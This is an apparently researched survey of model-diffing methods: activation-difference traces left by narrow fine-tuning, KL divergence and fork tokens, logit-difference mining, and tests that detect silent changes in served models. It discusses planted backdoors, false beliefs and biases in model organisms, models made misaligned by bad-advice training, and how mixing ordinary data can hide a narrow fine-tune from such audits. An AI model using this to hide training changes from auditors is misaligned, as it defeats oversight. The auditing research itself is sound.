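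The researchers then measured the change in cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A higher loss means worse predictions. Undoing the shift should raise the loss on the training documents if the shift helps the model predict them, and should lower the loss on ordinary web text if the shift is a bias that also affects other text.

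Both predictions held in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over three false facts. In Gemma 3 1B, undoing the shift also made the model clearly worse at predicting the training documents, but it became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text too.

For comparison, the researchers replaced activations along 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. They chose these over arbitrary vectors because the later layers may not use most arbitrary directions, so replacing activations along them would have little effect. In Qwen and Llama, the control directions had almost no effect. In Gemma, they raised the loss on ordinary text by about as much as the real direction did. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that inserting values from the original model does damage along any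 direction. The Gemma result on ordinary text therefore neither supports nor contradicts their explanation. On the training documents, the real direction still had a much larger effect than the controls.

### Overfitting to uniform data

The trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions on all of them by always making cake-related words more likely. It doesn't have to learn when cake is relevant, because training never includes a text where it isn't. Training on each document shifts the activations in a shared direction, so these shifts add up, while shifts specific to single documents partly cancel. Averaging the activation differences over unrelated texts can detect the constant shift that results.

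Other work suggests that such shifts are common. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had generalised surprisingly far beyond their fine-tuning data. The models had been fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In many cases, the addition amounted to one constant steering vector, and a steering vector trained from scratch produced the same generalisation. This held even for backdoors, which would seem to need a change that takes effect only when a trigger is present.

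Most of the ADL organisms also used LoRA, so LoRA itself might have caused the constant shift. But the trace became slightly stronger when three models were retrained on three false facts with all weights free to change. In Gemma 3 1B, it was so strong that relevant tokens were readable from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the base model's.

They also tried to prevent the shift by removing the five mean-difference directions from the middle layer throughout training. A substantial trace still appeared, and the agent's results improved in only one of three models. Perhaps the model encoded the same information along other directions. Training on fewer documents weakened the trace, as one would expect if overfitting caused it, but also weakened the model's belief in the false fact.

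### Mixing in unrelated data

If uniform data causes the trace, adding unrelated text should weaken it, because a constant lean towards cake makes predictions worse on a text about football. A simple calculation shows why a little unrelated text might be enough. Suppose a shift of size s improves the predictions on each fine-tuning document by s − s²/2 and worsens them on each ordinary text by 5s². With r ordinary texts for every fine-tuning document, the net gain is greatest at

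s = 1 / (1 + 10r)

The best shift is 1 without ordinary text, 0.5 when ordinary text is mixed in at a ratio of 1:0.1, and 0.09 at 1:1. The factor of 5 is invented for the example, but adding ordinary text shrinks the best shift whenever loss on ordinary text rises steeply with the shift. The model can still learn the false fact if it learns to apply it only where it is relevant.

ADL's developers added 4,000 to 80,000 ordinary web texts to the 40,000 false-fact documents, for ratios of 1:0.1 to 1:2. They used three small models and three false facts. Even at 1:0.1, the added texts weakened the trace substantially. At 1:1, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting, and at 1:2, steered answers were about as far from the training data as the baselines. A few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio.

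The researchers also measured how well each model had learned its false fact, using a multiple-choice question, an open question and a task in which the model compares a true account with a false one. The trace in Llama 3.2 1B disappeared at the lowest ratio, but the model had also learned the false fact less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. It is therefore unclear how much of Llama's trace disappeared because the data was more varied and how much because the model had learned less.

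In a repeat of the projection experiment on models trained at 1:2, undoing the shift hurt predictions of the false-fact documents about half as much as before. It now also made predictions of ordinary text slightly worse, probably because the models had trained on that kind of text too.

Mixing ordinary chat data into the training had less effect on the models trained on bad advice. The agent with ADL still scored higher than the black-box agent with 50 queries, and the misaligned behaviour persisted. The level of misalignment depended much more on the kind of advice than on mixing. Financial advice produced the most misalignment and medical advice the least.

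In the abstract of the conference version, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences*, the researchers write that mixing is enough to remove the bias. In the full paper, they write more cautiously that it mostly removes the bias and that they can't rule out further problems. The results for Qwen and for the bad-advice models support the more cautious wording. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), a later study with overlapping authors, also reports that ADL becomes less effective as the share of unrelated data grows.

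### Broader fine-tuning

Chat training is a more realistic test, because it covers many topics and tasks. For the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, neither ADL's tokens nor its steered answers differed clearly from the baselines. The exception was one position in Qwen, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases such as “on this basis” as relevant to chat training.

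One weakness of this test is that chat training has no single subject, so it is hard to decide which tokens would count as a trace of it. The researchers also didn't have the real training data and used a public chat dataset instead. ADL did not produce a recognisable summary of chat training, but the activations may still contain a constant shift.

Models adapted to a professional field fall between these extremes. The researchers tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that accepts images as well as text. Other developers had trained one version on biomedical images, one on food and one on satellite and aerial pictures. The training examples in these datasets vary more than those used to train the narrow organisms. The relevant tokens almost disappeared, but the steered answers still showed a small effect.

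That small effect was sometimes enough for the agent with ADL and no queries to clearly outperform the black-box agent with 50 queries. With five queries, however, the ADL agent did no better than the black-box agents. The agents could send only text. After reading the ADL results, they often mentioned the right answer but then got sidetracked by describing imaginary pictures to the models. A simpler question would have worked, because the fine-tuned models often described the kind of image they had trained on when the researchers asked them to “Tell me about this image” without attaching one.

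### Challenges from 2026

In 2026, two other groups found that the trace depends heavily on how a model organism is made. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 organisms from two models with about one billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each organism had one of three quirks: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in readability therefore could not simply reflect the strength of the quirk, as they might have for Llama in the earlier mixing experiment.

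Researchers mixed quirk data and unrelated data in equal amounts and tested the OLMo organisms with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk harder to find in two of the eight comparisons and easier in two. It made little difference in the other four. The researchers conclude that mixing does not reliably make a quirk harder to detect.

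This contradicts the earlier result less than it first appears to. ADL doesn't use activation oracles. It does use the logit lens, and with that method mixed organisms tended to be harder to read wherever the results rose above the noise. Steering gave too little data to judge. Only two of the eight comparisons involved organisms trained on invented documents, the kind for which ADL's developers had reported the largest effect of mixing. Szablewski and colleagues also computed the differences on chat data, whereas ADL uses the first few tokens of web pages.

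Their other results support the original concern that narrow training makes quirks too easy to find. OLMo's developers published its full training data, so the researchers could build the quirk into part of that data and repeat one of the model's normal training stages, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The organisms made this way had the lowest or second-lowest scores for both activation oracles and steering in essentially every comparison.

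Quirks were even harder to find when they were passed on by distillation, which meant training a clean model of the other architecture on answers written by one of the organisms. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in organisms trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace, which students don't pick up because they see the quirk only in otherwise normal answers. That would fit the overfitting explanation, since a style shared by all documents is another constant that a model can learn.

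The other group found narrow fine-tunes that left almost no trace. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show a bias when answering medical questions. Some favoured rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. The researchers then scored each version's ADL Patchscope reading on a scale where 1 means no relevant tokens. Every version trained without mixing scored at least 0.989. In contrast, some OLMo models trained on invented documents about cake scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

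This result shows that narrow training does not always leave a readable trace, but the overfitting explanation can account for it. Training scored only the model's choice of answer, so a constant lean towards medical vocabulary would have brought no benefit. For each bias, the data also contained 500 questions without the relevant patient detail. Training rewarded the original answer on these questions, so a model that always leaned towards the biased answer would have done badly on them. The cake documents have neither safeguard, because the model learns to predict every word of them and none of them penalises a constant lean towards their subject.

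### What a trace tells an investigator

If ADL produces a coherent topic from unrelated text and the baselines don't, this is good evidence that the later checkpoint has had narrow training. The investigator doesn't need to know when that training happened or have the checkpoint from just before it. This could help someone who downloads a fine-tuned model with little documentation and wants to know what its last training stage was about. The rate of false alarms is uncertain, because the chat-training test covered only three pairs of models and one pair produced seven supposedly relevant tokens.

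A lack of readable tokens is much weaker evidence. The medical models had a planted bias but almost no trace, and the models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat remained misaligned as their trace faded. A developer could hide a narrow fine-tune by adding ordinary text, and in one small model 10% was enough. These experiments give little reason to expect ADL to find the change that matters in an ordinary update that changes many things at once.

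### Model organisms as benchmarks

The same findings cast doubt on tests of diffing methods. Researchers hope that a method that finds a planted change in a model organism will also find a natural one. But if narrow training leaves traces of its topic whatever text the model processes, a method can pass the test by detecting those traces and may still miss natural changes. Kassem and colleagues tested their crosscoder on ten organisms from the same four kinds of training, so the doubt applies to their results as well as to ADL.

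A model organism can also be unrealistically hard to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Heavy training may damage a model in ways that obscure the quirk, although a correlation can't establish that. A method could therefore score poorly on such a model because of the damage rather than its own weakness.

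Researchers disagree about the remedy. The ADL paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns its quirk. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to, because in all six of their comparisons it made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning came as bullet lists, compared with 1.5% in the original model.

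They prefer to train with DPO and then average the new weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

The value of q sets how much of its fine-tuning the model keeps, from none at q = 0 (the original model) to all at q = 1. In one model biased by patients' age, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while averaging brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style closer to the original's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the model to count as a successful model organism.

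Szablewski and colleagues instead recommend testing every detection method on organisms made in several ways, including distillation, and matched for how strongly they show the quirk. In their experiments, the ranking of training methods by how readable their traces were often changed with the quirk, the detection tool and sometimes the underlying model, so no single training method could represent the others.

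## Token-level KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence requires only next-token probabilities, whereas ADL needs activations. The investigator gives both checkpoints the same prompt followed by the same answer, then computes a single number at each token position for how much their predictions differ.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) gives the usual definition. If models P and Q have read exactly the same text up to some position, then at that position

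KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a prompt asks a yes-or-no question. Model A gives “No” a probability of 0.9 and “Yes” 0.1, while model B gives each of them 0.5. Then

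KL(A‖B) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL(B‖A) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

Neither number shows that B is more likely to output “Yes”, because both would be the same if the two words were swapped or replaced with two spellings of “colour”.

### Choices that change the result

The two directions differ because KL(P‖Q) weights each token by its probability under P. Suppose fine-tuning raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 and scales the others down. KL(later‖earlier) is then 0.60 nats, but KL(earlier‖later) is only 0.10, because the earlier checkpoint gives the token almost no probability and the token therefore gets almost no weight. This makes KL(later‖earlier) better for detecting new behaviour and KL(earlier‖later) better for detecting behaviour that the model has dropped.

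Some researchers average the two directions instead of choosing one, which gives 0.440 in the yes-or-no example. Others use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and gives 0.102. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) preferred it in *Sparse but Critical* because it can never exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. KL divergence can become infinite when one model gives a token zero probability.

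The investigator also has to choose which checkpoint writes the answers used for the comparison. Text written by the earlier checkpoint may never reach the situations in which the later one behaves differently. For example, if the later checkpoint has started to end its answers with a sales pitch, the earlier checkpoint's answers contain no pitch to compare. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses answers from both checkpoints and always takes P to be the model that wrote the answer. The advantage of this choice is that the sum of KL(P‖Q) over all positions, averaged over many answers sampled from P, equals the divergence between the two models' probabilities for whole answers.

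The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a method for training reasoning models to be safer, reports the average divergence between the trained model and its base model at each position in the answer. The divergence stayed high throughout the answers to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. Someone who tested only general prompts would have concluded that training had changed almost nothing.

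A large and varied set of prompts can still miss the behavior that changed. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman. They had a language model rate how likely each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, was to bring out the assumption, and only 57 were good candidates. Even on those, the trained model did not assume a female user significantly more often than the original did.

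Finally, many interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, typically the top 20 or fewer, so the investigator must decide how to handle the rest. Rescaling the listed probabilities to sum to 1 can hide a real change. Suppose the earlier checkpoint gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and two more specific words 0.2 each, while the later one gives the two specific words 0.5 each and "the" almost nothing. KL(later‖earlier) is 0.92 nats. If the investigator keeps only the later checkpoint's top two tokens and rescales, both checkpoints appear to give each word 0.5, and the calculated divergence is zero.

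*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) rescales the fine-tuned model's top ten tokens in this way because pretrained models often favour filler words such as “the” as the first token of an answer. This makes sense for a study of factual knowledge, but an investigator looking for unexpected changes might want to know that the fine-tuned model no longer favours filler words.

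The tail of the distribution can also contain most of the evidence that two models differ. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for services that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. On answers of up to 400 tokens from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, when a service swapped 10% of its answers, the test detected it 69% of the time using the full vocabulary but only 8% of the time using the top 20 tokens. On 30-token answers, restricting the test to the top 20 tokens made no difference.

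### A changed answer can disappear in the average

A typical answer has hundreds of positions, so the investigator has to combine hundreds of divergences into one score for each prompt. Taking the mean can hide the most important change. Suppose fine-tuning changes the prediction at only one position in a 200-token answer, the opening "No", while on another prompt it only adds a formatting habit that contributes 0.05 nats at every token. The second prompt will have the higher mean unless the divergence at "No" is at least 10 nats.

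| Change | Mean over 200 tokens | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One answer token, 0.368 nats | 0.0018 | 0.368 |
| Formatting habit, 0.05 nats at every token | 0.05 | 0.05 |

By the mean, the formatting habit scores 27 times higher than the changed answer. The maximum reverses the order.

Such a change can realistically affect only one position, because both models are given the same text. Once that text contains "No", both models predict an explanation of why the answer is no, and they may agree on nearly every word. The disagreement would spread only if each model continued from its own answer.

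The maximum can be high because of a single unusual position, which is more likely in longer answers. A high percentile is a compromise between the mean and the maximum, but in this example even the 99th percentile would miss the changed token, which is one position in 200. It is safer to keep the divergence at every position and use the mean only as a rough measure of overall change.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured how far fine-tuned models normally diverge from their base models, using 66 pairs. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. These figures are per byte, so they can't be compared directly with a mean per token. An ordinary fine-tune therefore produces about two-fifths of the divergence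 found between random models of the same type, and a small but important change could easily go unnoticed within it.

### Where the divergence falls within an answer

Several studies have plotted the divergence against the position in the answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared models before and after DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and found that the divergence was high for the first tokens and then fell sharply. It suggests that the reward signal in preference data is mostly in the opening of a response, and that later tokens follow from the earlier ones. Similarly, safety training often teaches the model to open with a refusal and changes little after that. *SAVeR²* reports that the divergence on safety prompts continued past the opening, and presents this as evidence that its method affects more than the first few tokens.

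Some words nearly always come first, so the effect of position can be confused with the effect of wording. To separate the two, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes the average divergence of each frequent token and subtracts the average for all tokens at the positions where it occurs. If “Sorry” averages 2.0 nats but the opening positions average 1.8 across all tokens, only 0.2 nats belong to “Sorry” itself.

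The most detailed study is *Sparse but Critical*, which examines reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers had the trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B write 32 answers to each problem in AIME 2024, a competition set, and compared their predictions with the base model's at every token. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL, which restricts the updates more tightly.

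On average, the divergence was highest at the start of the answer, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats it and stops. Individual answers varied a lot and could have sharp peaks anywhere. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, changed many more positions and raised the divergence throughout. How much dilution matters therefore depends on the kind of training.

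The Qwen team then tested whether the few divergent positions matter. The base model wrote the answers, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to the trained model's 25%. In the reverse experiment, inserting about 29 tokens from the base model into the trained model's output lowered its accuracy back to 8%. With DAPO, which had improved the model more, raising accuracy from 8% to 44% took about 280 tokens, or 8% of the text.

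A training run that triples a model's accuracy can thus leave its predictions unchanged almost everywhere, so a low mean KL divergence is poor evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. In the experiment, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three at more than 80% of the divergent positions, which suggests that truncated probabilities are often enough to find such changes.

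It is harder to tell from these tokens what the model now does differently. Many of the substitutions looked interchangeable to a human reader, although they changed the reasoning that followed. The words themselves are also a poor guide, since “the” was among the most common tokens at divergent positions even though the two models agreed on the great majority of its occurrences.

### Fork tokens

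A natural next step is to go to the positions where two models disagree most and see what each writes from there. Kempf and colleagues tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. They had one of the models answer WildChat prompts, then ran both models over the answers and scored every position:

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two predictions. Entropy, −Σ P(v) · log P(v), measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and is zero if the model is sure. In the yes-or-no example, the entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats, so the score is 0.368 / 1.018 = 0.361. If the divergence were the same but each model had an entropy of 3 nats, the score would be 0.061. Dividing by the entropies lowers the score at positions where both models are unsure and many continuations would be acceptable.

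The researchers called the highest-scoring positions fork tokens. At each one, they gave both models the prompt and the answer up to that point and sampled 20 short continuations from each model. A language model then read the two sets and proposed hypotheses about how the two models differed.

The method found real disagreements, but most were about formatting. At one fork, in an answer about a system of equations, all 20 continuations from the preview put the formula in double dollar signs, which LaTeX, a typesetting language, displays on its own line. All 20 from the stable version used single dollar signs, which keep the formula within the sentence. At another fork, in a reply to a request for an anniversary message, the preview always used heading marks for its options and the stable version always used bold type. At a third, in a reply about a computer mouse that kept disconnecting,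 the stable version wrote nearly the same heading 18 times out of 20, while the preview's headings varied.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that methods working at the level of tokens may be inherently bad at producing abstract hypotheses. Their score probably contributed to the result as well, because it strongly favours positions where both models are nearly certain. Three cases show how strongly:

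| First model | Second model | KL | H₁ + H₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| “No” 0.9, “Yes” 0.1 | “No” 0.5, “Yes” 0.5 | 0.368 | 1.018 | 0.361 |
| “No” 0.9, “Yes” 0.1 | “No” 0.1, “Yes” 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.650 | 2.70 |
| Heading 0.99, bold 0.01 | Heading 0.01, bold 0.99 | 4.503 | 0.112 | 40.2 |

A switch from headings to bold type scores about 15 times higher than a reversal from "No" to "Yes", only because the models are more certain about their formatting. Models follow formatting conventions with near certainty, so formatting differences will tend to fill the top of the list. An investigator could leave out formatting tokens or read further down the list, but the Gemini comparison had no planted differences to test whether this would reveal anything more interesting. Another possible explanation is that the two versions differ mainly in style. When the same researchers had a language model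 compare whole answers, it also reported mostly differences in structure and tone.

### Using divergence to choose what to study

High divergence is more useful for finding positions to examine with other tools. Jacob and Santiago, two researchers in the MATS training programme, used it this way in a two-week project on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations at layer 13 of 26. Many of its 18,000 features were active on any given text, and the researchers needed to know which ones accounted for a change in behaviour.

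The researchers began with an answer the chat model had written to an inappropriate request to translate a phrase, and measured the divergence between the two models' predictions at each token. Divergence was high at the word “you”, where the base model gave a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark, the likely start of a translation. When they replaced “you” with the quotation mark and let the base model continue, it translated the phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% when they left “you” in place. This one token therefore accounted for part of the chat model's refusal, though clearly not all of it.

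The next step was to find the feature behind the disagreement. For each feature's vector v, the researchers calculated how fast the divergence would change if they added a little of v to the base model's activation:

attribution(v) = ∂ KL(p_base(λ, v) ‖ p_chat) / ∂λ

Here λ is the amount of the feature added, and the slope is taken at λ = 0. A large negative slope means adding the feature moves the base model's prediction towards the chat model's. Adding the feature with the most negative slope made the base model predict “you” with a probability of 0.9 and halved the divergence at that position.

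The same calculation works for a group of prompts if the divergences are summed over all the answer tokens. With prompts that asked the model to play a character, it identified a feature whose removal stopped the chat model from role-playing. With unanswerable questions, such as which religion is best, it identified one that made the model express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer. These are a few selected cases from a short project, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. But they show a sensible way to combine the methods, using the divergence to find where the models differ and a feature or steering experiment to help explain the difference. Looking at the terms of the KL sum one token at a time takes less work as a way to get an explanation, and leads to signed lists of the tokens that became more or less likely.

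### Detecting silent changes in served models

Companies sometimes change the language models they serve online without telling anyone. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before the company noticed, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders can check for such changes without access to saved checkpoints by sending the same prompt every day and comparing the model's predictions.

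A model's token probabilities can change even when its weights do not. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran identical models with different software versions and graphics processors, and got slightly different log-probabilities. They also ran two open models locally and through several services, picking the most likely token at every step, which should give identical text. In 100 queries, the answers never matched exactly. Even on one machine, the results can depend on which other requests it is processing at the same time. Comparing two checkpoints therefore requires running both on the same system, and comparing one with itself to measure how much divergence comes from noise alone.

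Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with the noise by repetition. They send the prompt “x”, a single letter, ask for one token in reply and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. After repeating this several times before and after a possible change, they average each token's log-probability and take the mean absolute difference:

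S = (1/n) · Σ |ā_i,before − ā_i,after|

If the values for three tokens change from −0.1, −2.5 and −4.0 to −0.3, −2.1 and −4.3, then S is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.3. To check whether this is more than noise, the researchers pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split gives an S at least as large. Unlike KL divergence, S gives an unlikely token as much weight as a likely one.

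The method was tested on five open models and 290 versions of them altered by adding random noise to the weights, removing weights, or fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps. With ten replies from each model being compared, it scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means always ranking a changed model above an unchanged one. A test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compares sampled text scored 0.670. The method could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on a single example. Fine-tuning with LoRA was harder to detect because one step changed a small model's weights about 3,000 times less.

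The prompt “x” can detect the fine-tuning even though it is unrelated to the training data, which were ordinary chat conversations. Fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights, so almost any prediction shifts a little. For the same reason, detecting a change does not show whether it matters.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (a particular model as offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but there is no way to tell how many were real changes to a model. They contacted four providers, of which two did not reply and two declined to give details. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because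 of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

Only 23% of the accessible endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language model APIs, returned log-probabilities. A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), does without them by finding prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. The method depends on the temperature, the number the logits are divided by before they are turned into probabilities. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50:50 to 50.25:49.75, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the favoured token's probability rises to more than 99.99%.

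With five such prompts and three samples of each, the test scored 0.90, close to the score of the method that uses log-probabilities, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. But with only three samples, a prompt that splits 50:50 between two tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days when they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, and they found eight.

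An auditor who has the weights of the model that a service claims to run can check each returned answer directly. *DiFR* (2025) compares the returned tokens with those that a trusted copy would choose from the same random seed. It detects 4-bit quantization, a compression of the weights that saves memory, almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Without a shared seed, the test from Mei and colleagues scores how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

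z = Σ (−log p(token) − H) / √(Σ σ²)

At each position, H is the claimed model's entropy, which is the average surprise of tokens sampled from it, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. The test is closely related to KL divergence because, if another model wrote the text, the text's average surprise under the claimed model equals the other model's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two. The test counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

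Honest endpoints differ in their temperature and other sampling settings, so the researchers fit a temperature to each batch of answers and set the alarm threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests per audit, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the substitute was one version of the previous Qwen release, the test almost never detected it on long answers, even if a quarter of the answers came from that model.

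The false alarm rate depended heavily on what the researchers counted as legitimate. When they left out settings that penalise repetition, the alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, though its weights may have been exactly as advertised.

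All these tests can detect a change in weights, hardware or instructions, but they don't show which one changed. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap check to decide when to investigate further. They could directly confirm one of the eight lasting shifts in the 2026 study. The provider's public changelog showed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

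## Signed logit differences and the tokens they point to

KL divergence doesn't show which tokens became more likely, and it gives almost no weight to tokens that have low probability under both checkpoints, even if fine-tuning changed their logits a lot.

Suppose that at some point in a text about football, the earlier checkpoint gives "cake" a probability of 1 in 100,000. Fine-tuning raises the logit of "cake" by 3 and leaves all other logits alone. This multiplies the odds of "cake" by e³, or about 20, so its probability becomes about 1 in 5,000. Someone reading sampled answers would hardly ever see the word, and the KL divergence is tiny. A smaller change to a likely word has a much larger effect on KL:

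| Token | Rise in logit | Probability | KL(later‖earlier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cake" | 3 | 0.00001 → 0.0002 | 0.0004 nats |
| "match" | 0.41 | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.0201 nats |

The divergence for "match" is about 50 times higher, although its logit rises only about a seventh as much. The signed logit difference shows both changes at their full size:

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_ft,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

Here ℓ is the logit of token v after the text x. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a token with a positive difference hasn't necessarily become more likely. But such a shift doesn't change how tokens rank by their differences within a context, and differences in log-probability rank them the same way.

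A token's logit could rise in one context by chance, so the useful signal is a rise that recurs across unrelated texts. Kocher and colleagues measured such rises in a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about cake baking. The logit of "cake" exceeded the original model's in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. "Applied", a word with no obvious link to baking, rose in 20,179 contexts, by an average of 0.67.

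### How Diff Mining builds its list

Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues developed, searches for these recurring rises. The investigator takes 1,000 texts from a general web corpus and runs both checkpoints on the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, they compute the logit difference for the whole vocabulary and keep the 100 tokens that rose most. They then count how often each token made the top 100:

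s(v) = number of contexts x in which Δ_v(x) is among the 100 largest

The 100 tokens with the highest counts form the final list. If the differences were noise of equal strength for every token, each token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would reach the top 100 in about 0.07% of contexts. In a model trained on the cake documents, "Technique" reached the top 100 in 20.1% of contexts, "Precision" in 12.2% and "Frozen" in 9.6%.

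Taking the mean or median of the logit differences gave noisy or empty results. A variant that worked counts the contexts in which a token's logit rose by any amount. In tests on one cake model, the settings mattered little. A few hundred texts, about 10 positions in each and a cutoff of at least 100 tokens were enough for good results.

The lists also include tokens unrelated to the subject of the training. For the model that learned to love cats from number sequences, "cats" came first and the code fragment ";base" second. For a model trained to hint at the secret word "smile", the list included "selfies", "emojis" and many tokens that join a dash to a word, such as "—you". A Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning gave "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which fit its new style well.

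The method as described counts only increases in logits, although the abstract of an earlier version by Kocher and colleagues also mentions suppressed tokens. An investigator could swap the checkpoints in the subtraction to find words that a model has started to avoid.

### Splitting the list into topics

A single ranked list mixes everything that the model learned. To separate the parts, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a standard way to find topics in collections of documents. They put the logit differences into a table M with one row for each context and one column for each token. Each row keeps only its largest rises, and all other entries are zero. The factorisation then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to M:

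M ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a topic, a set of weights on tokens. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic in one context. Suppose that M covers three contexts and the tokens "cake", "oven", "code" and "script":

| Context | cake | oven | code | script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two topics reproduce this table exactly. A baking topic with weights (2, 1, 0, 0) has strength 2 in the first context and 1 in the second, and a coding topic with weights (0, 0, 1, 1) has strength 3 in the third. No entry in W or H may be negative, so topics cannot cancel each other. Tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts therefore end up in the same topic. An optional penalty makes a token less likely to belong to several topics.

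The researchers tried this on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about cakes and one about a code comment that supposedly makes reviewers skip the lines below it. They asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words such as "Script" and "Source", plus a stray "Cake". The other three reflected form rather than subject and consisted of lower-case word endings, words with the same spacing and capitalisation, and fragments in capital letters, which match the headings in the training documents.

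The factorisation separated the two subjects, but an auditor would have needed to choose the number of topics without knowing how many subjects there were, and then recognise that three of the five topics were about neither subject.

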